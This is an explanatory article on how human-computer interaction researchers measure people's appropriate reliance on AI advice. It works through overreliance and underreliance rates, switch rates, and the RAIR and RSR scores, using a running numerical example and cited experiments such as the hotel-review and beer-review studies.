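# Measuring appropriate reliance on AI advice by whether the AI was correct

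## What counts as relying on an AI's answer?

Appropriate reliance on AI advice means following the advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers study it by giving people a series of small decisions, each with an AI's recommendation. A participant might sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, or name the object in a grainy photograph. The researchers know the right answers, so they can look separately at what people do when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

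This is mostly bookkeeping, but research groups have attached the same words to different calculations, so a few definitions have to come first.

*Advice* here means the answer that the AI recommends for one case. Psychologists often use the word more broadly. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) count any opinion or information that an advisor shares with a decision maker about a specific problem, including hints on how to decide. The *reference answer* is the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score the person and the AI. For some tasks, it is very reliable. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, and they knew which reviews were fake because crowd workers had written those for research. Where the reference answer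 is only an expert's opinion, a mistake in it will make good advice count as bad.

The *first answer* is the person's answer to a case before seeing the advice, and the *final answer* is their answer after seeing it. Not every experiment collects a first answer, and without one, researchers can't tell whether the person changed their answer after seeing the advice.

### Reliance and trust

Schemmer and colleagues distinguish reliance from trust, although the two mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. Reliance is a person's observable behaviour in response to advice. For trust, they use a definition from Lee and See's 2004 work on automation, which describes it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A customer may distrust a bank advisor and still conclude that the advisor's recommendation is the best option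 available, or trust the advisor in general and turn down this particular recommendation.

Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by comparing people's answers with the advice they received. In the hotel-review experiment, participants rated statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Average trust ratings were almost identical for people who saw only the advice (4.45) and people who also saw explanations of it (4.40). But those who saw explanations were more likely to give up a wrong first answer for correct advice. That difference was right at the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05), so it is weak evidence by itself, but it illustrates how behaviour can change while trust ratings stay almost the same.

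Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, 20 of which also collected subjective ratings. They warn against reading much into the ratings. A person can report high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them, whether or not their shared answer is right.

### Why following all the advice is not the goal

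Much of the earlier research on AI advice aimed to get people to accept more of it, which makes sense only if the advice is always correct, as with a calculator. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer alone but misses it after following mistaken AI advice. Someone who always follows the AI will also be exactly as accurate as the AI, even if they know enough to correct some of its mistakes.

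Appropriate reliance is therefore commonly defined case by case, as following the advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is *overreliance*, and rejecting correct advice is *underreliance*.

This standard is demanding because the person does not have the reference answer and must tell good advice from bad by some other sign, which sometimes does not exist. Schemmer and colleagues, drawing on Talone's 2019 work on robotics, distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can recognise, from random errors, which have none. If all of an AI's errors are random, people do best by always following it if it is more accurate than they are on average, and never following it if it is less accurate. Wang and colleagues made a similar point about automation in 2008. If the machine is right 99% of the time and the human 50%, they argued, constant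 reliance is appropriate because it gives the best performance.

Suppose an AI is wrong in one case out of a hundred, and a person has no better policy than to follow it every time. A researcher who scores case by case would still count that one case as overreliance. The score therefore means that the person followed wrong advice. Whether they were careless depends on whether they could have noticed the error.

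### Asking once or asking twice

Researchers run these experiments in two main ways. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used both in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, where participants sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories with the help of an AI classifier.

In a *one-stage design*, which Tejeda and colleagues call concurrent, the person sees the case and the advice together and gives only a final answer. This is close to how people use many real systems, since showing the recommendation at once simplifies the work and can save time. But when the final answer matches the advice, researchers can't tell from the data whether the advice changed the person's mind or the person reached the same answer without it.

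A *control group*, which answers the same cases with no AI advice, helps somewhat by showing how well people do unaided. (Tejeda and colleagues instead had the same participants alternate between blocks of cases with advice and blocks without.) But a separate control group cannot show what answer a particular person would have given on a particular case without advice.

A *two-stage design*, or sequential design, asks for the person's own answer to a case before showing the advice. The person then gives a final answer, which may be the same. In the hotel-review experiment, participants read a review, classified it as fake or genuine and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction and could revise their answer. The researchers could see directly who changed their answer and in which direction, though having to answer first may itself alter how people use the advice.

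Psychologists ran experiments of this kind long before anyone applied them to AI. They call the arrangement the judge-advisor system, and the founding paper is *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). According to *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017), Sniezek and Buckley found that taking advice fit neither research on group decisions, which mostly studied equals who reach a judgement together, nor research on individual decisions, which left other people out. When someone takes advice, one person (the judge) is responsible for the decision and the other (the advisor) only contributes to it. Sniezek and Buckley wanted to isolate the effect of the advice from the rest of the social interaction, so the judge usually forms an opinion before hearing from the advisor and may adjust it afterwards.

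In a typical experiment, reported in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025), students estimated the airline distance between two European capitals, saw an earlier participant's estimate, and then estimated the distance again. Schultze and colleagues consider some findings from three decades of such work very robust: people give more weight to better advice, but they still give too much weight to their own opinion, and taking independent, well-meant advice makes them more accurate.

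These experiments were already similar to studies of AI advice. As Treffenstädt points out, in many of them the advisor was absent, and the judge saw only computer-generated numbers or answers from an earlier study. The bigger change was in the kind of question people were asked. Judge-advisor researchers often prefer numerical estimates, which let a person move part of the way towards the advice, so a single case gives a graded measure. When the choice is between "fake" and "genuine", the person can only keep the first answer or switch, so the researcher needs many cases to get a meaningful percentage.

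Schultze and colleagues also found that participants' first estimates improved over the course of the experiment as they saw other people's estimates, particularly when the advice was good. A first answer is therefore independent of the advice on its own case, but advice on earlier cases may have influenced it.

Most research on appropriate reliance now uses the two-stage design. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of 22 papers used it and 4 used a one-stage design, with some using both. The review probably overstates the two-stage design's share a little, because it left out papers that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching, and several of the measures it looked for cannot be computed without a first answer.

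### Eight sequences and a running example

In a two-stage design, each case yields a first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer. Each is either right or wrong, so there are eight possible sequences.

A made-up example shows how they differ. Suppose one person makes 100 decisions with two options each, such as sorting 100 hotel reviews into fake and genuine. The AI's advice is right in 70 decisions and wrong in 30. The person's first answer is right in 45 of the 70 and in 15 of the 30. That leaves 25 disagreements in which the AI is right and 15 in which the person is right. After seeing the advice, the person switches to it in 15 of the 25 disagreements where the AI is right and in 6 of the 15 where it is wrong. The person never changes a first answer that matches the advice.

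| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What the person does | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Keeps a correct answer that the advice matches | 45 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Drops a correct answer that the advice matches | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Keeps a correct answer against wrong advice | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gives up a correct answer for wrong advice | 6 |
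| Wrong | Right | Right | Gives up a wrong answer for correct advice | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Keeps a wrong answer against correct advice | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Drops a wrong answer that the advice matches | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Keeps a wrong answer that the advice matches | 15 |

In a *confirmation case*, the person's first answer matches the advice. There are 60 here, 45 with correct advice and 15 with wrong advice. The two zeros in the table are a simplification, since real participants occasionally abandon an answer the AI has confirmed. Tejeda and colleagues make the same simplification in a statistical model of advice taking, where people always keep an answer that agrees with the advice.

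The descriptions in the table hold only for tasks with two options, where the person and the AI must have given the same answer if both are wrong. In a task with 16 categories, the person may label a photograph of a bear as a dog while the AI labels it as a cat. Both are wrong, but the AI's answer doesn't confirm the person's, and the person still has to resolve the disagreement.

Researchers disagree about how to treat confirmation cases, especially the 15 in the last row of the table. What Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which about 10 of their 22 papers follow, counts those 15 as overreliance because the advice was wrong and the person's final answer matched it. Schemmer and colleagues leave them out. They argue that when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell objectively whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.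 They also see an ethical difference between a person who gave up a correct answer because of the AI and one who could not have solved the case anyway. The person in the example over-relied 21 times on the broad reading, which includes the 15 cases, and 6 times on the narrow one. Neither reading is a mistake, but readers need to know which one a paper means by "overreliance".

Accuracy is easier to agree on. The person's first answers are right in 60 cases out of 100, and the AI's advice is right in 70. The person's final answers are right in 69, because the advice led them to correct 15 errors and spoil 6 correct answers. The advice helped, but the person would have done slightly better by copying the AI every time. Someone who could tell good advice from bad in every disagreement would have been right in 85.

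A more stubborn person might see the same 100 cases and the same advice, and give the same first answers, but switch to the AI's answer in only 9 of the 25 disagreements where the AI is right and in none of the 15 where it is wrong. This person also ends up with 69 correct answers, without ever replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

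## What can be learned from final answers alone?

The two people at the end of the running example both finish with 69 correct answers, although one follows the AI much more readily than the other. A researcher can detect this difference using only the advice, the final answer and the reference answer for each case, all of which a one-stage design supplies.

The simplest score is the *agreement rate*, the share of final answers that match the advice. The first person's final answer matches the advice in 60 of the 70 cases where the AI is right and in 21 of the 30 where it is wrong, so their agreement rate is 81%. The stubborn person's is 69%, which happens to equal their accuracy.

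The first person's 81% agreement rate overstates their reliance on the AI. They had already chosen the AI's answer in 60 cases before seeing it, so they would have scored 60% without looking at the advice. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, measured agreement but considered it a looser measure of trust than switching, because it includes cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

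We also can't infer much about accuracy from agreement. Suppose we know only that someone agreed with the AI in 81 of the 100 cases. They got 89 answers right if they followed all 70 pieces of correct advice and 11 of the wrong ones, but only 51 right if they followed all 30 pieces of wrong advice and 51 of the correct ones.

### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

Researchers can narrow this down by calculating agreement separately for correct and wrong advice. The *overreliance rate* is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the final answer matches the advice. The *underreliance rate* is the share of cases with correct advice in which the final answer differs from the advice. For the first person, these rates are 70% (21 of 30) and 14% (10 of 70). *From Text to Trust* (2025), a study in which people predicted incomes and criminal reoffending with an AI's help, uses these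 definitions.

| Score | First person | Stubborn person |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 81 of 100 (81%) | 69 of 100 (69%) |
| Overreliance rate | 21 of 30 (70%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Underreliance rate | 10 of 70 (14%) | 16 of 70 (23%) |
| Accuracy | 69 of 100 (69%) | 69 of 100 (69%) |

Each person makes 31 mistakes. The first person makes most of them by agreeing with wrong advice, while the stubborn person makes almost equal numbers by agreeing with wrong advice and by rejecting correct advice.

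The scores are tied together arithmetically. Write *p* for the AI's accuracy, *O* for the overreliance rate and *U* for the underreliance rate. In a task with two options:

agreement rate = *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)*O*

accuracy = *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*)

For the first person, following correct advice contributes 0.60 to both agreement and accuracy. Following wrong advice adds 0.21 to agreement, for a total of 0.81, and rejecting wrong advice adds 0.09 to accuracy, for a total of 0.69.

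The second line means that if a paper defines "appropriate reliance" as the share of all cases in which people follow correct advice or reject wrong advice, that share is accuracy under another name. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with 240 people who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, acknowledges this. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) also acknowledge it in *Does More Advice Help?*, where they report the share as appropriate reliance but add information by reporting separate rates for overreliance and underreliance.

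With more than two options, people can reject wrong advice and still answer incorrectly. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people a picture of a meal and asked them to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who saw its suggestion with a simple explanation chose the AI's ingredient 64% of the time, a different wrong ingredient 27% of the time, and the right one 8% of the time. Estimating accuracy on these questions from the 64% overreliance rate alone, by assuming that all other answers were correct, would give 36% instead of 8%.

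Underreliance doesn't have this complication. When the advice is the only correct answer, any other answer is wrong, however many options there are.

A low overreliance rate is also easy to achieve on its own. A person who rejects everything the AI recommends has an overreliance rate of 0% but an underreliance rate of 100%, so researchers need to report both, and many don't. Among the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured accuracy, 13 overreliance, 8 underreliance and 8 agreement. All 8 papers that measured underreliance also measured overreliance, and another 5 measured overreliance but not underreliance. Agreement is probably more common in the wider literature, given which papers the review left out.

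### One name, several totals

The 13 papers in that count do not all calculate "overreliance" the same way. The term can refer to several fractions that differ greatly.

It can be unclear whether to divide by the cases with wrong advice or by all cases. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) define overreliance as the percentage of decisions in which a person accepts an AI's incorrect prediction. Taken literally, this definition divides by all decisions and would give the first person in the running example a score of 21% instead of 70%. But in their own example, someone who agrees with the AI 80% of the time when it is wrong has an overreliance of 80%, so they clearly mean to divide by the wrong-advice cases.

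Other definitions have no worked example. Schemmer and colleagues quote Wang and Yin's 2021 definition of appropriate trust as the "fraction of tasks" in which people used the model's prediction when it was right and did not use it when it was wrong. This wording suggests dividing by all tasks, and overreliance calculated the same way would again be 21%.

Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The 70% is the chance that this person ends up with the AI's answer when the AI is wrong. The 21% is the share of all their answers that match a wrong answer from the AI. It would fall if the AI made fewer mistakes, even if the person were just as ready to go along with the remaining ones.

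Some researchers change what they count as well as what they divide by. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only correct first answers given up for wrong advice, the narrow reading that gives 6 cases in the running example. There are at least three ways of turning those 6 into a percentage:

- *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the first answer and the advice differ, and takes the share of those with wrong advice in which the person switches to it.
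- Raees and Papangelis, in the appendix to their review, divide by all initial disagreements, including those in which the AI was right.
- *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, divides by all the cases in which people were right to begin with.

| What counts as overreliance | Divided by | First person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer equals wrong advice | Cases with wrong advice | 21 of 30 (70%) |
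| Final answer equals wrong advice | All cases | 21 of 100 (21%) |
| Correct first answer given up for wrong advice | Disagreements in which the advice is wrong | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Correct first answer given up for wrong advice | All disagreements | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Correct first answer given up for wrong advice | All correct first answers | 6 of 60 (10%) |

The same person making the same 100 decisions can therefore have an overreliance score anywhere from 10% to 70%. A researcher with only the final answers has access to just the first two rows.

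This makes headline numbers hard to compare. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports an overreliance of 1.7%, while Buçinca and colleagues found 64%. But the 1.7% is a share of all the times people were initially correct, most of which may have involved no wrong advice. The difference therefore does not show that one group was more careful than the other.

The review itself has the same problem. Its appendix formula counts only cases where people changed a correct answer because of the AI, yet its list of 13 papers includes one by Buçinca and colleagues, who counted every agreement with a wrong suggestion.

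### Explanations that made people agree more

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiment that separates right from wrong AI advice, to find out whether people make better decisions when an AI explains its recommendations. They presented the paper, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in 2021 at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction.

Earlier studies had suggested that people make more accurate decisions when an AI explains its advice, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on detecting fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will tend to make them more accurate, whether or not it helps them recognise the AI's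 mistakes.

So they chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, with an AI that was right on 84% of them. Others answered 20 logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right on 65%. 1,626 people took part, with about 100 in each condition of the main experiment. The study used a one-stage design, and participants learned after each case whether they had been right.

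One group worked without help. Another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation for the recommended answer, and some of these saw one for the runner-up as well. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT questions.

The AI's help made people more accurate in all three tasks. On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while the AI alone was 84% accurate. When an explanation of the recommended answer was added, accuracy was 88%. No explanation in any task significantly improved accuracy over showing just the recommendation and confidence.

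Bansal and colleagues found that, on beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's recommended answer were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out, so if the researchers had looked only at overall accuracy, they might have concluded that explanations did nothing. The explanations seemed to make people more willing to accept the recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

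Book reviews were an exception, as the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews, so participants may have learned to rely on it less. Consistent with this, 30% of participants in the book-review task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% in the LSAT task.

The AI also made only 8 wrong recommendations on 50 reviews (84% accuracy) and 7 on 20 questions (65%). Everyone in a task saw the same cases, so the finding about wrong advice is based on many people's responses to a handful of errors. Bansal and colleagues chart the split with confidence intervals but don't report significance tests for it.

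Later experiments have shown that the pattern is common but not inevitable. In five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance when people can easily use them to check the AI's answer. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, found no benefit from any of the explanations they gave to 274 participants. Explanations that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice.

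Bansal and colleagues' AI was built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, but a later study found a similar result with the newer GPT-4. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge, with the model's advice, whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Written explanations increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, with no significant effect on accuracy. Highlighting parts of the text did not have the same effect on reliance.

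### The same mistake without the advice

Chen and colleagues' experiment also shows the main weakness of these rates. Participants judged some cases without seeing any AI advice, and the researchers still measured how often they were wrong on cases the AI got wrong. Because there were only two options, a wrong answer on those cases was always the same as the AI's.

By this score, tutors "over-relied" on AI advice they had not seen 52% of the time, and people recruited online did so 54% of the time. When they could see the AI's label, the rates were 66% and 76%. Seeing the label raised both rates, but most of the apparent overreliance was present without it.

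Casolin and colleagues' main objection to the traditional view of reliance is that final answers alone don't show how the advice changed what people would have answered without it.

In the running example, the first person agreed with wrong advice 21 times, but in 15 of those cases they had already made the same mistake. Someone who started with the right answer in all 30 cases where the advice was wrong, and switched to the AI's answer in 21 of them, would also have an overreliance rate of 70%. The stubborn person never gives up a correct answer for a wrong one, but still has an overreliance rate of 50%.

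Good scores are just as ambiguous. The first person follows correct advice in 60 of 70 cases, but had already found the right answer in 45 of those 60. In the final answers, these 45 cases look the same as the 15 in which the AI corrected a mistake.

The problem is less severe when there are more than two options. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal task, people without AI help were wrong about the ingredient in 51% of the cases where the AI would have been wrong, but they had many wrong ingredients to choose from. Someone who picks the AI's wrong ingredient from a list of ten is more likely to have been influenced by the AI, though both may have made the same tempting error independently.

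Harder cases can make the rates misleading in another way. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which confidence was low, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. People adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, which the paper treats as a sign of overreliance. Yet on the questions the AI got wrong, people with this help were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than people without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Even those who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 29% of the time, so many of the people who adopted one would probably have got the question wrong anyway.

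Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the rates themselves. If researchers randomly assign people to see explanations or not, and both groups answer the same cases, the groups should make about the same number of mistakes on their own. A difference in overreliance between them is therefore evidence that the explanations had an effect. This is why Bansal and colleagues could draw conclusions about explanations without recording first answers, although they could not tell which individual agreements the AI had caused.

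### When the final error is what counts

A good reply to this objection is that people affected by a decision often have no reason to care where a mistake came from. A patient who gets the wrong dose is equally badly off whether the AI misled the health worker or repeated the health worker's own error.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of community health workers in India known as ASHAs, concentrates on overreliance as the more serious failure. An ASHA who rejects a correct answer from the chatbot falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so at worst the system has added nothing, but she may give the wrong dose if she acts on an incorrect answer.

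This reasoning depends on having a decent fallback. A health worker who rejects a correct warning about a dangerous drug interaction can do as much harm as one who accepts bad advice. But the reasoning is still a good reason to report the two rates separately, because someone who knows how much harm each kind of error does in a particular setting can then weigh them. The first person in the running example and the stubborn person were both right 69 times, but that doesn't make them interchangeable.

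The rates also help the people responsible for the system decide what to fix. Of the first person's 31 mistakes, 21 occurred when the AI was wrong, so a more accurate AI might have prevented them. In the other 10, the person rejected the AI's correct answer. Improving the AI's accuracy would not prevent those mistakes unless it also made the person more willing to accept its advice.

The rates are harder to use for deciding whether people should have the AI at all. In the running example, the person agreed with wrong advice 21 times. Withdrawing the AI would prevent only 6 of those mistakes, because the person would make the other 15 anyway, and it would bring back 15 errors that the AI had corrected. A hospital manager could not work out from the final answers how many errors withdrawing the AI would prevent or bring back.

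## What does recording the person's own answer first make measurable?

If the hospital had recorded each answer before showing the advice, the manager could count how many answers the advice had changed, and in which direction. The simplest measure is the *switch rate*, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. The first person in the running example disagrees with the AI in 40 cases and switches in 21, a switch rate of 52.5%. The stubborn person switches in 9 of 40, or 22.5%. The switch rate excludes the other 60 cases, in which both people had already chosen the AI's answer and which raised their agreement rates.

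Eight of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report a switch rate, often alongside an agreement rate. The review describes the switch rate as the percentage of decisions in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. Taken literally, this means dividing by all 100 decisions, which gives the first person a switch rate of 21%. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) divides only by the decisions in which the person's first answer differed from the advice, which gives 52.5%.

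He and colleagues gave 249 people four-option logic questions and advice from an AI that was right on two-thirds of them. People's final answers matched the advice 66.5% of the time, but when their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer only 45.3% of the time on average. The switch rate can't be calculated from the agreement rate alone.

A high switch rate is good when the AI is right and bad when it is wrong, so it helps to calculate the rate separately for each case. The first person switches in 60% of disagreements when the AI is right (15 of 25) and in 40% when it is wrong (6 of 15). The stubborn person switches in 36% when the AI is right (9 of 25) and never when it is wrong.

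Another measure is how often people end up with the correct answer after initially disagreeing with the AI. He and colleagues call this accuracy with initial disagreement, and 5 of the 22 papers in the review use it. The first person ends up right in 24 of 40 disagreements, 15 times by switching to the AI's correct answer and 9 times by keeping their own correct answer. Always switching would have given them 25 correct answers and never switching would have given them 15, so their choices were about as accurate as always deferring to the AI.

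This measure removes the easy cases in which everyone agreed, but it still combines two skills in one number. The stubborn person also ends up right in 24 of 40 disagreements, with 9 correct switches and 15 correct refusals.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

In the workshop paper *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022), Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues proposed two scores that measure these skills separately. Their 2023 paper on the hotel-review experiment defines the scores more formally.

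*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers the cases in which the person starts out right and the AI is wrong. Each score is the share of those cases that end with a correct answer:

RAIR = cases with a wrong first answer, correct advice and a correct final answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

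RSR = cases with a correct first answer, wrong advice and a correct final answer ÷ all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

For the first person, RAIR is 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60 and RSR is 9 ÷ 15 = 0.60. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and someone who resolved every disagreement correctly would score 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to do this in practice, partly because people can't detect an AI's random errors.

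| Score | First person | Stubborn person |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Accuracy after disagreement | 24 of 40 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| RAIR | 15 of 25 (0.60) | 9 of 25 (0.36) |
| RSR | 9 of 15 (0.60) | 15 of 15 (1.00) |

These scores have caught on quickly. Among the papers in Raees and Papangelis's review, 10 use RAIR and 9 use RSR.

He and colleagues' results illustrate why the split is useful. After a first set of six questions, they asked people how many they thought they had answered correctly. People who guessed too low switched about as often as people who guessed exactly right (0.50 and 0.53), but they were more accurate after disagreements (0.65 against 0.53). Most of the difference was in RSR, which was 0.67 for those who guessed too low and 0.41 for those who guessed right. The two groups' RAIR scores were closer, at 0.65 and 0.58.

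It would be risky to conclude that modesty makes people better at resisting wrong advice, because He and colleagues sorted people by their estimated number of correct answers minus their actual number. People who did well by luck were therefore more likely to count as underestimating themselves. Among the underestimators who then took a tutorial, RSR fell from 0.72 to 0.30 on the next six questions. He and colleagues attribute the fall to the tutorial, but the RSR of a group selected partly for good luck would probably have fallen anyway.

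### Taking the overreliance rate apart

First answers also let researchers split the overreliance rate into mistakes people had already made before the advice (15 of the first person's 21) and correct answers they gave up after it (the other 6).

In a task with two options, if people never abandon an answer that the AI confirms, we can write this as a formula. Let *w* be the share of wrong-advice cases in which the first answer is already wrong:

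overreliance rate = *w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − RSR)

For the first person, *w* is 0.50, so the overreliance rate is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.70. Suppose this person knew more about hotels and started out right in 24 of the 30 cases instead of 15, but was just as likely to give up a correct answer when the AI disagreed. Their rate would fall to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.52. A researcher with only the final answers might think this person had become more critical of the AI, when they had only become better at spotting fake reviews.

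The same is true of underreliance. In the 70 cases where the advice was correct, the first person was wrong at first in 25 and didn't switch in 40% of those, so they rejected correct advice in 10 of the 70. Someone who is rarely wrong at first will have a low underreliance rate even if they ignore the AI when they are wrong.

### Leaving out the cases where the AI agrees

RAIR and RSR both ignore confirmation cases. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) give an example of how these cases can mislead. An AI gives 20 pieces of advice, 10 correct and 10 wrong, and a person's first answer is right in 10 of the 20 cases. If 8 of those 10 correct first answers are in cases where the AI is also right, the person will look very accurate on correct advice.

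In a task with two options, this person could ignore the advice and still appear to follow 8 of the 10 correct recommendations and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Their RAIR would be 0 and their RSR 1, as they should be for someone who never switches.

In their 2023 paper, Schemmer and colleagues note that nobody can tell whom a person relied on when the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer all match. They also consider people who abandon an answer that the AI has just confirmed. They doubt that this is reliance, since the person has followed neither the AI nor their own first judgement. If the person and the AI were both wrong at first and the person then finds the right answer, Schemmer and colleagues would rather call it collaboration.

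These are good reasons to exclude confirmation cases from a measure of how people handle disagreement. But excluding them removes 60 of the 100 decisions in the running example, including 15 in which the AI confirms the person's wrong answer.

Those 15 cases can matter even though the answers don't change. Suppose a doctor wrongly thinks a scan is clear, but is unsure enough that they would normally ask a colleague. If the AI also says the scan is clear, the doctor may send the patient home instead. The advice has made the doctor more confident in a mistake, but RAIR, RSR and accuracy will be the same as if the doctor had never seen it.

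Asking people how confident they are before and after they see the advice can show whether they become more confident in a mistake when the AI confirms it. Schemmer and colleagues measured confidence this way in the hotel-review experiment, but they added up the changes over all 16 reviews, so increases for confirmed mistakes can't be separated from increases for confirmed correct answers.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 400 crowd workers answered hard LSAT questions with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, rating their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after the advice. When the advice disagreed with their own answer, their confidence rose more if they followed bad advice or rejected good advice than if they handled the disagreement correctly (p = 0.02). So people can become more confident in a mistake after receiving AI advice. But the analysis covers only disagreements, and the effect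 seems most likely when the AI confirms the person's own answer.

For this reason, some researchers prefer scores that keep all eight sequences. Those who stay with RAIR and RSR can at least report how many confirmation cases there were and how many were shared mistakes.

### More than two options

When a person and an AI give different wrong answers, it is less obvious what the person ought to do.

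*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* used RAIR and RSR in a task with three possible diagnoses: a common cold, influenza and dengue. Suppose the patient has influenza, the participant first says a cold and the AI says dengue. The participant and the AI disagree, so the case counts towards the switch rate. But it counts towards neither RAIR nor RSR under the formulas the paper takes from Schemmer and colleagues, because the first answer and the advice are both wrong.

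*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, whose LSAT questions had five options, does count such cases in RSR. A participant who keeps their own wrong answer gets credit for self-reliance, and one who switches to the AI's different wrong answer counts as over-relying. The paper's reasoning is that switching couldn't have improved the answer, so the person would have done better to think for themselves and perhaps learn something. That seems sensible for a student practising for an exam. It is harder to see why a doctor should get credit for keeping a wrong diagnosis but be marked down for switching to a different wrong one.

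The choice of definition can change the score a lot. Suppose the task in the running example had more than two options, and that in 10 of the 15 cases where the first person and the AI were both wrong, they had given different answers. Suppose also that the person switched to the AI's answer in 8 of those 10. The person would still finish with 69 correct answers. Their RSR would still be 9 of 15, or 0.60, under Schemmer and colleagues' formula, but 11 of 25, or 0.44, under the broader definition. Their switch rate would rise from 21 of 40 to 29 of 50.

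More options also give people another way to lose a correct answer. A person who starts out right may see the AI's wrong advice, doubt themselves and switch to a third answer that is also wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' formula for RSR counts this as a failure because the final answer is wrong, even though the person never adopted the advice. RAIR is simpler because the AI's advice is the only correct answer in the cases it covers, so the person can be right only by agreeing with the AI.

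### The hotel-review experiment

Most of these later papers got their scores from the 2023 hotel-review experiment, whose results are easy to misread.

Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They randomly assigned half to see only the AI's advice and half to see explanations as well, and later excluded one person from the group with explanations. Participants received 5.83 euros plus 12 cents for every correct answer. They practised on two reviews, learned whether they had been right, and then judged 16 more without feedback. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

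The AI was a support vector machine, an older and fairly simple kind of classifier. It was 86% accurate on hotel reviews in general, but only 50% accurate on the reviews participants saw. The researchers chose 4 fake reviews that the model had labelled correctly, 4 fake reviews that it had labelled incorrectly, and the same numbers of genuine ones. This gave them enough wrong advice to study, which 16 typical reviews would not have done.

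The explanations highlighted words in the review according to how strongly they had pushed the model towards "fake" or "genuine". Schemmer and colleagues expected the explanations to raise RAIR by drawing attention to patterns people hadn't noticed. They had no firm expectation for RSR, because an explanation that makes no sense might help people catch an error, but people might also take the presence of any explanation as a sign that the AI was competent.

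| Result | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

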